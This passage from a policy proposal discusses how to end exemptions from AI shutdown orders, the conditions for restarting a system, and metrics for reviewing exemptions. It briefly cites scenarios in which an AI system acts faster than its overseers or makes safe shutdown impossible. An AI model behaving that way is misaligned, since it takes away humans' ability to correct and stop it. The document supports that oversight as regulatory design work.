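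The second signature should come from someone outside the team that used the exemption. The regulator can then verify a sample of closures itself. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a U.S. House bill on shutdowns, the company confirms that it has carried out an order, and the government checks this by audit, on-site inspection or technical records. The regulator should use the same methods to check that an exemption has ended.

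### Restarting a system after a shutdown

A shutdown order also needs a way to end, or the hospital will depend on its exemption indefinitely. The American bill requires the company to preserve the model's weights and technical records, which makes an investigation and a restart possible. But it sets no end date for an order and no conditions for lifting one, so a company that appealed would not know what it had to fix.

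NC12 is better on this point. It would require the operator to report the incident and take measures to prevent a recurrence before a data centre could resume operations. But the condition applies to the data centre as a whole. If the order had closed a building because of one tenant's rogue agent, a hospital with systems in the same building might have to wait for the report on that agent. The regulations should let unaffected tenants restart first.

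*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) proposes more specific conditions. If an AI system acted faster than its overseers could intervene and caused losses, its operator would have to do three things before it resumed:

- audit everything the system did while oversight was inadequate
- repair the harm
- change the design so that the same gap cannot recur

If something had made a safe shutdown impossible, the operator would also have to restore the ability to shut the system down before it took any more safety-relevant actions. On a strict reading, this requirement would cover a hospital that cannot manage without the system. A restart is therefore a good time to ask every exempt operator what progress it has made on a fallback.

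Auditing every action could take months for a model that answers millions of requests a day. A regulator could shorten the wait by letting the model restart in stages. Accounts that can return only risk scores could resume first, once the vendor had shown in a live test that it could stop the system again. General use would follow when the vendor had fixed the fault, and any dangerous capability would stay off until the audit was complete. Each account's exemption would end when that account returned to normal service.

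Three more paragraphs would complete the model clause:

19. Each registered operator rehearses its exemption twice a year, from notice to closure, at least once at night and without warning. It reports how long each step took.
20. An exemption ends when the operator no longer needs it, when its time runs out or when the regulator lifts the order. The operator and the vendor complete the closing steps within four hours, and someone outside the team that used the exemption signs the record. A daily pause requires only that the vendor block the account.
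21. Every shutdown order states the conditions for restarting the system. The regulator reviews the order every 30 days and publishes its reasons for continuing it.

### What a reviewer should measure

Marsh recommends that managers review a few figures on bypasses at least monthly, including emergency bypasses, extensions, repeats and overdue returns to service. With five similar measures, a reviewer could tell whether an AI exemption is working. The thresholds are starting points that a regulator should adjust with experience.

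| Measure | Bad reading | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|
| Time to grant | Any grant slower than the function's tolerable outage | Too few duty officers, or out-of-date contact details |
| Share of uses upheld in the audit | Under 80% | A vague trigger, or a weak check before use |
| | 100% every year | Reviewers who approve everything |
| Uses per service | Far more than at similar services | False claims, or routine work that needs an ordinary permission |
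| | None, even during a shutdown | Staff who do not know about the exemption or are afraid to use it |
| Renewals | Most exemptions reach the sixth renewal | Nobody is building a fallback, or the order has lasted too long |
| Time to close | More than four hours after the need ended | Nobody has the job of closing it, or the credentials do not expire |

The reviewer should look at the slowest grant, because an average can hide a delay that is too long. If nine grants take five minutes each and a tenth takes 90, the average is 13.5 minutes, which looks safe for a function that can wait 30 minutes.

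The measures are also more useful together. If grants are fast but the audit upholds few of them, that suggests the regulator is checking too little beforehand. If grants are slow and the audit upholds nearly all of them, honest hospitals are probably waiting for checks that catch almost nobody. The regulator could then move some of those checks to after the grant for accounts that can do little harm.
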